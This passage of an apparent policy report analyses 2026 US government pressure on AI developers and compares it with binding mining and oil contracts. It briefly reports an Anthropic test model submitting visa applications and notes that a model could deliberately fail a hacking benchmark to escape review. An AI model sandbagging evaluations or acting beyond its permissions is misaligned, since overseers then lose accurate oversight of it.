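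OpenAI's decision makes sense even if nobody threatened it. Suppose, using invented figures, the delay cost the company $100 million and export controls like those on Anthropic would have cost it $2 billion. OpenAI would then expect to save money by agreeing if it thought refusing carried more than a 5% chance of such controls. Its executives had watched what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and could easily have put the chance higher. They may also have shared the government's worries about hackers, in which case the government didn't need to threaten them.

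The administration finished the framework in early August, roughly on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day, but that an official would not describe its contents. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or even who has a copy. A small developer might therefore have to follow a procedure that only its larger rivals have read.

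### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI, with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, perhaps because they found it harder to refuse their own president.

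*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four commitments. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor should also assess them. An independent board committee should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

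The president called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord creates no legal duties. Its text mentions that lawmakers might one day turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". But the threat of a law is weak because the president has resisted calls for new AI rules and praises the companies for "self-policing". In Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements, companies concede little when a law is unlikely.

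The administration has since followed up through a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October its leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is also planning a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other failures. According to a White House account of the meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

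The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines agreed with the six companies.

| What each company should do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
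| Try to have independent directors meet and check compliance | End of January 2027 |

These dates will soon let outsiders see which companies have fallen behind, as they could with the safety frameworks promised in Seoul. The deadlines are less demanding than they look, however, because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no date by which they must finish. Each company also hires its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors often reported falsely. The board committee may require little change at OpenAI, which already has a safety committee that can halt a release.

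### Is this a licensing system?

In a Center for American Progress article, Conner argues that the US government now in effect runs a licensing system. He says no single step created it, but officials now decide which standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. He also argues that the controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every other developer, so companies that volunteer are not really free to refuse.

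Some people with different politics agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology and markets, says the June order establishes "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" whose rules are never spelled out.

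Others reply that nothing compels a company to take part. Cooper and colleagues point out that the order contains no binding commitments, so companies can choose when and how to engage. They expected that a company that refused would face criticism if its model later did harm. But they wrote on 8 June, four days before the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and criticism now looks like a small part of the risk. An article in Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licence without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. This legal point still holds, but a court can block only what someone challenges, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request.

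*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, treats the government's benchmark as a first step toward a mandatory system. Congress could later require every developer to take a test that already exists.

The companies are legally free to refuse, but a leading American developer would take a large risk by doing so. However, Conner's case rests mainly on two interventions in one month, and it is hard to know how the administration would treat a refusal until a company refuses. In both interventions, officials acted on worries about particular models rather than to enforce a written safety commitment, so they might not intervene over a missed audit.

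### What the government can take away

The US government can pressure an AI company in several ways. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to supply what is needed for national defence.

| Lever | What a company could lose | Use in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Public contracts, and sales to other contractors | The Pentagon's action against Anthropic | The state may need the product |
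| Export controls | Foreign customers, or a whole public launch | Fable and Mythos in June | May help Chinese rivals, as RANE warns |
| Investigations | Time, money and reputation | The FTC's subpoenas | Slow |
| Threatened legislation | Freedom to choose its own methods | A hint in the White House accord | The president has resisted new rules |
| Defense Production Act | The freedom to refuse an order | A threat to Anthropic in February | Hard to combine with calling the company a danger |

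The longest dispute over any of these forms of pressure has been between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The government was pressing Anthropic to drop safety restrictions rather than keep them.

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 it asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a status meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the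 restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) observes that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the full measures took effect, whereas its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Procurement gave the government so much leverage mainly because the ban also reached Anthropic's other customers.

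The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

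On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The judges found, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. They concluded that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin had found that the company couldn't alter a model after the Pentagon installed it, but her finding doesn't rule out changes made before installation.

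The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and keeping it out of defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Congress may also limit the Pentagon's power to use the label. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of a July hearing, mentions a defence bill that would forbid the Pentagon to apply it to an American company for declining contract terms.

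The pressure doesn't seem to have made Anthropic drop either restriction. It may have had more effect on Anthropic's rivals, since OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon within about a day of the ban. The government also weakened its threat by showing how much it wanted the product. Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed its chief executive about a new contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation. He wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Michael is now a vice chair of the task force and is building the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its failures. Anthropic might hesitate to report promptly to an official who had called it "a hostile party".

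### What informal pressure costs

Governments can apply informal pressure very quickly. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, while Europe's car makers had 14 years between their voluntary promise and their first binding target. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and even that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with public disclosure and court review.

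His main complaint about the present system is secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions in the hacking benchmark could train its model to pass, or to fail on purpose and escape review. But that risk doesn't explain why the government hasn't published the rest of the framework, such as how a developer applies and who makes the final decision.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to cut off most of its users, while OpenAI received a request before its launch and waited 12 days. The difference may be justified, because Fable was already on sale and one model may have been more dangerous. Or officials may have been harsher on a company they were already fighting in court. Conner also raises a hypothetical in which an administration gives its own party's campaign committee, but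 not the other party's, early access to a new model. Under an unpublished framework, the public might never find out.

A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has little chance of a useful appeal. The June order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic could challenge its label because the Pentagon had made a formal decision under a statute, but OpenAI had only agreed to a request. Courts are also slow compared with AI releases. Judge Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, which is quick for a court, but the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted only 12 days. The Washington court took more than six months to decide.

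A new president could also undo all of this. Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office, and a successor could revoke the June order just as easily. The accord is even more fragile because nobody would need to revoke it. The companies would lose little by abandoning it if the next president didn't care whether they kept it. Companies may therefore be reluctant to build expensive testing procedures around either document, although auditors and safety teams could still be useful to them for other reasons.

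### Could Britain, Australia or Singapore do the same?

Britain, Australia and Singapore have some of the same means of pressure as the United States, but theirs are weaker. Export controls, the most striking American one, work because the leading developers are American companies. An Australian export ban on Claude would not stop Anthropic from selling it anywhere else. Britain is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Parliament could regulate the work done there. But Google LLC, an American company, signed the British memorandum, and it could move some of that work abroad.

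All three governments buy software and could stop buying it from a company that broke its promises. Australia and Britain have promised not to favour their partners in procurement, but they may still be able to exclude a supplier on safety grounds if they would treat its rivals the same way. All three are much smaller customers than the US government, though, and a British ban seems unlikely to alarm a hundred of Anthropic's corporate clients.

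Each country can also pass laws for its own market. A developer could respond by withdrawing, which would hurt local businesses that rely on its models. Withdrawal is a more believable threat in Australia or Singapore than in the United States, because the developer would lose fewer customers. Australia and Singapore probably have the most influence when a company wants something that only they can give, such as permission to build a data centre there.

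The American framework may also limit what companies can share with other governments. The June order doesn't forbid developers to show models to foreign safety institutes, but it provides for American access before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners, and it gives American officials a say in who those partners are. If the British institute counts as one of them, it has to wait until the American access period ends. For example, if OpenAI gave the US government a model on 1 March and planned a public launch on 31 March, a full 30-day American review would leave the British testers no time before the launch. OpenAI could avoid this only by delaying the launch or shortening the American review.

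Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open. The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers would fit this reading of the order, and the administration has published no rule that would stop it from asking again. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy sees the American system as a problem for any country that depends on these models.

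Export controls could restrict sharing even if the framework doesn't. The June controls cut off everyone except US citizens, presumably including most of the British institute's staff. Anthropic could not have given Britain access under such an order without breaking American law, even if it had promised that access in a binding contract with the British government.

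## How do mining and petroleum agreements make promises binding?

States have bargained with powerful foreign companies over oil and minerals for more than a century, mostly through written contracts. A *host-government agreement* is a contract between a state and an investor that sets the terms for a mine, oil field or pipeline, often for decades. These contracts contain much of what the AI memoranda lack, including deadlines, inspection rights and penalties for breach.

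### Concessions, production sharing and mining agreements

The oldest form of agreement is the *concession*, in which the state lets a company extract and sell the resource in return for royalties and taxes. The OECD notes that concessions are common in both mining and petroleum, while the *production-sharing contract* is typical of petroleum. Under this contract, the state keeps ownership of the oil, and the company pays for the exploration and loses that money if it finds nothing. If it finds oil, it takes some to cover its costs and shares the rest with the state, according to Supporting Inclusive Resource Development's *Resource Development Agreements* (2019), an East African training course.

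Petroleum and mining agreements differ partly because state ownership is more common in petroleum. State-owned companies control more than half of the world's oil reserves and use production-sharing contracts to hire private investors, as IGF and ATAF's *Designing and Implementing Production Sharing Contracts for the Mining Sector* (2022) explains. Mining has fewer state companies, so governments usually license a private investor and tax it.

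A *mining development agreement* adds terms to such a licence. *Mine development agreements*, a guide by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, describes them as supplementing local law or exempting the company from laws that would deter it from investing. The Commonwealth's *Mining Contract* (2025), a model for its member governments, gives the company exclusive rights to a mining area and imposes obligations to the state and local communities. The labels for these agreements are about as unreliable as "memorandum of understanding", and *Mineral Agreements in Developing Countries*, an older survey, lists seven of them.

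Early concessions often demanded little work. In 1901 Persia gave William Knox D'Arcy exclusive oil rights over most of the country for 60 years. A government that signs such a deal can't do much if the investor leaves the land idle. The investor, in turn, may spend billions before it sells anything, and it can't move the mine if the government then raises its taxes. Long, detailed contracts try to deal with both problems. By 2009, the International Bar Association's mining lawyers thought that negotiating a licence and royalties was no longer enough. They began writing a model agreement that also covered social and environmental matters, according to IISD's *The IBA's Model Mining Development Agreement*.

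### What Angola required of an oil company

In November 2006 Sonangol, Angola's state oil company, signed a production-sharing contract for Block 5/06, an offshore area. One of the other parties was a subsidiary of VAALCO, a small oil producer from Houston. The English translation, VAALCO's *Production Sharing Agreement*, shows how Sonangol tried to make sure the companies would explore.

The contract gave the companies four years to survey 1,000 square kilometres with sound waves and drill two "obligatory Exploration Wells". If they wanted three more years, they had to survey another 600 square kilometres and drill two more wells. They also had to spend at least $32 million in the first phase and $27.2 million in the second, but a company that finished the work automatically met the spending target, so Sonangol couldn't penalise it for spending less.

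The companies had to pay $10 million for each well they did not drill. A well abandoned because of technical difficulties still counted as drilled if they had spent $10 million on it. If they had spent less, they could drill a substitute or pay Sonangol the difference. These terms allowed for technical failure, but the companies could not escape their obligation by giving up early.

Sonangol also required the companies to supply a financial guarantee, usually a bank's promise to pay, within 30 days of signing. The guarantee started at $32 million ($10 million for each of the two wells and $12 million for the survey) and shrank as they completed each piece of work. If they missed the deadline for the work, they would "forfeit the full amount of the financial guarantee" that remained. This is a *performance bond*. It lets a state collect the money first and leaves the company to dispute the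 payment afterward, whereas a state with only a contract may spend years in court before it receives any money.

VAALCO's Angolan subsidiary might have had few assets of its own, so Sonangol could require a corporate guarantee from each company in the group. In such deals, a guarantee normally commits the parent to pay if the subsidiary can't. The companies' duties were also "joint and several", so Sonangol could claim the whole amount from any one of them.

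A company that missed its drilling deadline would also lose the land, apart from any areas where it had found oil worth producing. Even those areas would go back to Sonangol if regular shipments had not begun within three years of the discovery. The threat of losing land is strong when the land is valuable, because Sonangol can offer it to a competitor, but a company may be glad to return land that looks worthless.

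The contract gave Sonangol several ways to check on the work. The companies had to keep full records in Luanda, report production every month and hand over copies of all their geological data. Sonangol's staff had "full and free access to the Contract Area at all convenient times", and the companies had to give these staff the same facilities in the camp as their own employees of similar rank.

Sonangol could end the contract if a company stopped production for more than 90 days without good reason, or if it "intentionally submits false information". The company first had 90 days to fix the problem. For a serious fault in running the operations, Sonangol could instead make the group choose a different company to run them.

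Someone has to plug the old wells after the income has ended, when a company has little reason to stay and do it. The Angolan contract therefore required the companies to pay money to Sonangol for this purpose. Sonangol could order them to plug the wells, and it would release the funds to pay for the work. If the money ran short, however, the two sides only had to "agree on the method of covering the additional costs".

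VAALCO's contract in Gabon requires it to update its estimate of closure costs and pay into a similar fund. As of March 2019, it had set aside $11.4 million and recorded total clean-up liabilities of $15 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2019), a quarterly report to American investors. The World Bank's *Mine Closure*, a guide for governments, likewise includes cost estimates and financial assurance in the law a country needs.

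### What happened to the wells

Sonangol and the companies started the four-year first phase on 1 December 2006, so the first two wells were due by the end of November 2010. Angola extended the phase to November 2014, but the companies still drilled neither well. VAALCO then entered the second phase, which added two more wells to the two carried over. It had to drill all four by November 2017 and would owe $10 million for each one it failed to drill, according to Hart Energy's *VAALCO Enters SEP Offshore Angola*.

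The companies drilled one well in 2015. In November 2016 VAALCO told Sonangol, the state's oil company, that it was withdrawing. The agreed payment for the three undrilled wells was $30 million, of which VAALCO's share was $15 million. A Sonangol subsidiary was responsible for the other half, so Sonangol would have been collecting that half from its own subsidiary.

In early 2019, VAALCO settled its $15 million share for $4.5 million in cash and gave up $3.3 million that the Sonangol subsidiary owed it. The total of $7.8 million was about 52% of its share. VAALCO (2019) announced the cash payment in July, more than twelve years after the contract began, and its chief executive thanked the Angolan authorities for their "pragmatic approach". Angola may have accepted so little to avoid arbitration or to stay on good terms with other investors, but the company's filings don't give its reasons.

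The contract made VAALCO pay something for walking away, which a memorandum could not have done, but Angola never got the three wells. With a fixed payment, a company also knows what a breach will cost and can choose to pay instead of drilling. If a well would cost $25 million and the company had become convinced that it would find nothing, paying the full $10 million would save it $15 million.

A dispute in the Timor Sea ended similarly. In May 2015 the regulator of an area shared by East Timor and Australia claimed about $17 million from a group of companies, mainly for exploration they had not carried out in 2013. Oilex's *JPDA 06-103 Joint Venture* (2015) put Oilex's own share at $1.7 million. The group counterclaimed $23.3 million, arguing that the regulator had wrongly ended the contract. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oilex settles East Timor dispute* reports that Oilex eventually settled for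 $800,000, payable in the 2021 and 2022 financial years. That was a little under half of its share, paid at least seven years late. In both cases the company negotiated its way out of a precise obligation once it wanted to leave, though two settlements are too few to show how much companies usually end up paying.

### How the state binds itself

Once a company has built a mine or drilled its wells, the state may be tempted to change the deal. A *stabilisation clause* protects the company from later changes in the law or entitles it to compensation for them.

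The strictest kind of stabilization clause freezes the law as it stood when the parties signed. Libya used one in the oil concessions it granted from 1955. Under clause 16, the company's contractual rights "may not be infringed except by agreement of both parties", and later changes to the petroleum regulations did not apply to those rights unless the company consented. The Angolan contract has an economic-balance clause. Angola can change its laws, but if a change harms the rights or benefits in the contract, the parties must amend the contract to "restore such rights, obligations and forecasted benefits".

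If a new safety law cost an oil company $20 million, a freezing clause that covered the law would let the company refuse to comply. Under the Angolan clause, the company would have to comply but could ask for a larger share of the oil to make up the $20 million. That clause covers a change in "any Law" and makes no exception for safety, so the state could end up bearing the cost of new safety rules.

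The Angolan contract also gives the government less reason to change the terms. Sonangol's share of the oil left after costs starts at 30% and rises with the companies' profits, reaching 90% once their annual return is 35% or more. If the field is very profitable, the state already receives most of the gain and doesn't need a new tax to get it.

A company also needs somewhere to bring claims against the state. States can usually claim immunity from lawsuits in other countries' courts, and foreign investors often distrust the courts of the state they are suing. Contracts therefore tend to send disputes to arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges, and companies usually want the hearing held abroad. Angola insisted on holding it in Luanda, in Portuguese and under Angolan law. In return, Sonangol accepted that the arbitration clause was "an explicit waiver of immunity". If either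 side refused to choose an arbitrator, the president of the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris would choose one for it. Without this term, a state might be able to block a case by ignoring it, as Libya tried to do.

### Texaco v Libya

Texaco and a partner held fourteen Libyan concessions. Libya nationalised 51% of them in 1973 and the rest in 1974. It promised a committee to set compensation, but there was no sign that it had appointed any members. When the companies demanded arbitration, Libya refused to name an arbitrator. The contracts allowed the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint a sole arbitrator in that case, and he chose René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor. Dupuy held the arbitration in Geneva. Libya never took part, but Dupuy considered a memorandum in which it had objected to arbitration.

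In his award of January 1977, excerpted in TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic*, Dupuy accepted that a state has the right to nationalise property. But Libya had granted these concessions for at least 50 years and had agreed to clause 16. Dupuy reasoned that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a promise, so it can't cite that sovereignty to excuse breaking the promise.

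Dupuy also held that international law governed the contracts, partly because they referred to general principles of law, so Libya couldn't escape its obligations by changing its own law. Casebriefs' *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Co. v. Libya*, a student guide, treats a reference to general principles as enough to make a contract international. Dupuy did not treat Texaco as a state or the concessions as treaties, so his award is consistent with the International Court's decision in the Anglo-Iranian Oil case.

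Dupuy ordered Libya to restore the companies' rights. Libya didn't, but in September 1977 it agreed to supply them with $152 million worth of crude oil over 15 months, and the companies ended the case. The award is a weak precedent because a single arbitrator decided it after hearing only one side. Two other arbitrators who heard similar claims against Libya in the 1970s refused to order it to return the concessions. Still, the companies got a substantial payment from a government that had denied their right to arbitrate.

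Investors now have stronger protection. Many states have joined a 1965 convention that set up an arbitration centre at the World Bank, and they must enforce the centre's awards of money as if their own courts had made them. Under many investment treaties, a foreign company can bring a claim against a state even if the two never signed a contract. States can rarely use these treaties against a company, because the company has promised nothing in them, so a state that wants to bring its own claim to arbitration usually needs a contract with the company.

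### Contracts approved by an Act of Parliament

Western Australia, which produces most of Australia's iron ore, has contracts ratified by statute, called State Agreements. The first, in 1952, was for an oil refinery. According to the Western Australian Government's *State Agreements*, the government uses them for large, long-lived projects that need something ordinary law doesn't provide for, such as a private railway.

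The bargain can be very large. In a 1964 agreement recorded in the Western Australian Government's *Iron Ore (The Broken Hill Proprietary Company Limited) Agreement Act 1964*, BHP sought a mineral lease and rights to export ore, and in return undertook to build a port, a railway, and processing and steel-making plants.

Ratification allows the government to promise things that a minister could not promise alone, because parliament can suspend its own laws, whereas a minister cannot do so by signing a contract. Western Australia's *Iron Ore (Hamersley Range) Agreement Act 1963*, which approves the agreement behind one of the state's major iron-ore mines, lets the company enter certain land "notwithstanding any other Act or law". It also exempts the company's railway from part of the Public Works Act, and the renewal of some of the company's rights from part of the Mining Act.

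An Act also removes most doubt about whether the officials had authority to sign, the problem that defeated the Idaho farmers' claim against the US government's crop insurer. It puts the original terms on the public record, though later changes may be less visible. The government told Alison Xamon, a member of the state's parliament, that some variations need a new Act, while others only have to be shown to parliament or can be made by simple agreement. Ratification doesn't bind the state forever, because a later parliament can repeal the Act.

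### Who gets the protection?

| Device | Example | Whom it mainly protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work programme | Two wells in four years, or $10 million for each one missed | The state, as owner of the oil | The company can pay instead |
| Performance bond | $32 million for Block 5/06 | The state | Covers only the survey and the wells |
| Corporate guarantee | Each company in the Angolan group, if Sonangol asks | The state | The parent may also fail |
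| Surrender of land | Areas without a commercial discovery | The state | Weak if the land looks worthless |
| Inspection and termination | Access to the site and records; 90 days to fix a breach | The state, and sometimes workers and neighbours | Officials have to use their powers |
| Closure fund | $11.4 million in Gabon | The state and people living nearby | May be too small |
| Stabilisation clause | Clause 16 in Libya | The investor | May cover new safety laws |
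| Immunity waiver and arbitration | Dupuy's award in Geneva | Both sides, but especially the investor | Slow |
| Ratification by statute | The Hamersley Range Act | Both sides, but especially the investor | A later parliament can repeal it |

Most of these devices protect money. In Block 5/06, the companies' main safety duty was to follow standards "generally accepted in the international petroleum industry". They also had to carry insurance, obey Angola's rules on managing risk and pay for damage they caused. But the contract set no fixed payment for unsafe work. The whole bond depended on the survey and the wells, so a company could have drilled both wells carelessly and still got its bond back.

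Contracts can set firmer environmental duties than this. According to a ResourceContracts summary, Oilex's Timor Sea contract required it to clean up pollution to the regulator's satisfaction and to pay the costs if anyone else did the cleanup. Someone still has to notice the pollution and judge whether the company has done enough, which is harder than counting wells.

Western Australia's auditors have found a similar imbalance in how officials enforce mining conditions. Business News' *Focus needed on mining compliance* reports that Auditor General Colin Murphy found the state managed its financial returns from mining well but was weaker at monitoring and enforcing some social and environmental conditions. His report covered mining in general. HSF Kramer's *Auditor General's Report into the management of State Agreements* describes a 2024 audit of the 64 State Agreements, which criticised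 how little anyone could tell about their overall benefits. The audit also found that officials had been slow to carry out the recommendations of the previous audit, from 2004.

A long contract can also keep old rules in place. Alcoa has operated bauxite mines and refineries in Western Australia under State Agreements since 1961. The state passed its Environmental Protection Act in 1986, but the government doesn't expect Alcoa's mining to move to modern regulation under that Act until about 2027. Until then, the minister responsible for industrial development approves the company's mining plans, with conditions that the government calls stringent. That role gives the minister reasons to keep the mines open.

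Much of the protection people get comes from general laws and the inspectors who enforce them, so the contracts alone don't show that these governments neglect safety. Laws may be the better place for safety rules, because they apply to every company and parliament can update them, whereas a contract covers one investor and usually needs that investor's consent to change. Countries increasingly prefer mining licences that leave less to negotiate, according to *Comparing Mineral Regimes*, a CCSI study of 18 countries. But an inspector can't enforce a new safety law against a company that the state has already promised to exempt from it.

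## When have resource agreements failed, and does the comparison with AI hold?

A legally binding contract between a state and a company can still fail if the balance of power between them changes after they sign it. The economist Raymond Vernon described this process, the *obsolescing bargain*, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls his theory the best-known model of how multinational companies and host governments deal with each other.

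Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the company has spent its money on shafts, roads and processing plants that it can't take with it, these assets become what Eden and colleagues call "hostages". The government can then demand higher taxes or a larger share of the mine, and the company will probably agree, because leaving would cost it more.

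Suppose a mine will earn $1 billion a year after running costs. The company needs $600 million of this to recover its construction costs and make a reasonable profit, so it won't build if it expects the state to take more than $400 million. Once the mine is open, the company can't get the construction money back by closing it. If the state then takes $900 million a year, the company will regret building the mine, but it still earns $100 million a year more by staying open than by closing.

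A company that expects this may refuse to invest, or may insist on a stabilisation clause. Wolters Kluwer's *Investments in the deep freeze* accepts that the fear can be justified, particularly for large projects in emerging economies. But a government that imposes worse terms on one investor risks deterring others.

### Oyu Tolgoi

Mongolia's Oyu Tolgoi mine, run by the Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto, sits on one of the world's largest known deposits of copper and gold. The Mongolian state owned 34% of the mine but had borrowed the money for its shares from Turquoise Hill, which Rio Tinto controlled. The debt delayed Mongolia's first dividends.

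By 2021 Rio Tinto wanted to start mining underground, where the most valuable ore lay, but the work was late and over budget. Turquoise Hill estimated it needed another $3.6 billion, according to Engineering News' *Rio Tinto agrees to write off Mongolia's Oyu Tolgoi debts*. In December Rio Tinto's chief executive wrote to the prime minister offering better terms than a 2015 financing agreement, as Bloomberg News' *Rio Tinto to cancel Mongolia’s US$2.3B debt* reports. The next month Turquoise Hill waived the whole loan, by then $2.4 billion. The mine's board, which included representatives of the Mongolian state, approved the underground work at the same time, according to Rio Tinto's *Oyu Tolgoi partners reach comprehensive agreement and approve commencement of underground mining*.

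Vernon's theory explains part of this, since Rio Tinto had already sunk billions of dollars in a mine it couldn't move. But Mongolia also had good grounds for complaint, because an independent report it commissioned blamed the delays and extra costs mainly on management problems. Rio Tinto blamed difficult ground and the pandemic. Mongolia also had bargaining power because Rio Tinto needed its cooperation for an expansion that would cost $6.93 billion, according to *Rio Tinto and Mongolia settle feud over Oyu Tolgoi copper mine*. Mongolia could make a concession on the debt a condition of that cooperation.

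### How Chad abandoned its oil rules

In 2000 the World Bank agreed to support a group of companies, led by ExxonMobil, that planned to drill for oil in southern Chad and export it through a pipeline across Cameroon. Companies like to have such a lender involved because, as *Project Financing and Political Risk Mitigation* explains, in theory a government won't break an agreement if it could lose future loans by doing so.

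Chad was one of the poorest countries in the world, and the World Bank wanted the oil money to help poor Chadians. A 1999 law therefore divided the state's royalties and dividends in advance. It put 10% into a fund for future generations and most of the rest into priority sectors such as health, education and transport. The oil companies had to pay the money into an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending. These rules were far stricter than anything in the published AI memoranda.

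The first problem came within months, when Chad's government spent a large part of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The rules didn't cover the bonus, so Chad hadn't broken them.

Oil began to flow in late 2003, earlier than expected, and prices rose. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). In December 2005 Chad changed the law without the Bank's agreement, abolishing the fund for future generations and adding security to the priority sectors. A week later the Bank suspended payments on all its projects in Chad and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account.

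The account gave the Bank less control than it had hoped. One person told the evaluators that "the revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". For a time, the oil companies stopped paying into the account at Chad's request, after getting a waiver from the Bank.

In July 2006 Chad and the World Bank signed a memorandum of understanding, in which Chad promised to spend 70% of its entire budget on the priority sectors. It spent about 58% in 2007, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In 2008 the Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early, and Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million, about twelve days' revenue, within weeks.

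The World Bank could easily see that Chad had broken its promises, but the Bank's main penalty had become tiny compared with Chad's oil revenue. A binding AI agreement could develop the same weakness. A developer might take a $10 million performance bond seriously when it signs, but not after its revenue has grown twentyfold.

The evaluators blamed the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, while the government blamed insecurity, including rebel attacks on the capital in 2006 and 2008. The evaluators also thought the rules were too rigid and suggested softer targets, with reviews that became stronger the further Chad strayed from them. But they doubted that any design would have worked without the government's commitment. They still concluded that without the Bank, the pipeline would have had weaker environmental protection and Chad would probably have spent less on the priority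 sectors.

### How Western Australia cancelled its debts to Mineralogy

Wealthy democracies also break binding agreements. In 2001 Western Australia signed a State Agreement, a contract ratified by statute, with Mineralogy, a company controlled by the businessman Clive Palmer. The agreement allowed Mineralogy to propose iron-ore projects. The minister could postpone a decision or set reasonable conditions but could not reject a proposal.

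Mineralogy submitted a proposal in 2012, but the state argued that it didn't count as one under the contract. An arbitrator ruled in 2014 that it did, and the premier then set 46 conditions for approving it. A second award, in 2019, allowed the company to claim damages for how the state had handled the proposal. By July 2020 the two sides were in arbitration over those damages.

On 11 August 2020 the government introduced a bill to end the dispute, and it became law two days later. The Act cancelled both awards, stopped the arbitration and removed the state's liability. It also required Palmer and his companies to reimburse the state for anything it might still have to pay. The state's attorney-general told parliament that the government wasn't prepared to risk the cost of losing.

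In *Mineralogy Pty Ltd v Western Australia* (2021), the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the central parts of the Act. Mineralogy relied on a clause that set out how the parties could change the contract by agreement. The judges held that this clause limited the parties and did not restrict how parliament could make laws. They also rejected the argument that parliament had done a court's job, because a law can change people's rights even during a court case about them. Justice Edelman accepted that the Act might make investors warier of the state, but wrote that "those consequences are political, not legal".

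The court didn't decide whether some of the Act's other provisions were valid. The law firm Ashurst notes that the ruling rested on narrow grounds but fits two older decisions that recognised broad powers to change such agreements. An analysis on the legal website JD Supra suggests that companies may now avoid arbitrating in Australia when they have disputes with Australian governments.

An AI company that signed a binding contract with an Australian state government would have similar reasons for caution. It would have somewhat better protection against the federal government, because the constitution requires federal laws that acquire property to provide fair terms, and contractual rights can count as property. The legislative power that lets a parliament override a contract can also help the public, because parliament can use it to require a company to submit its models for testing.

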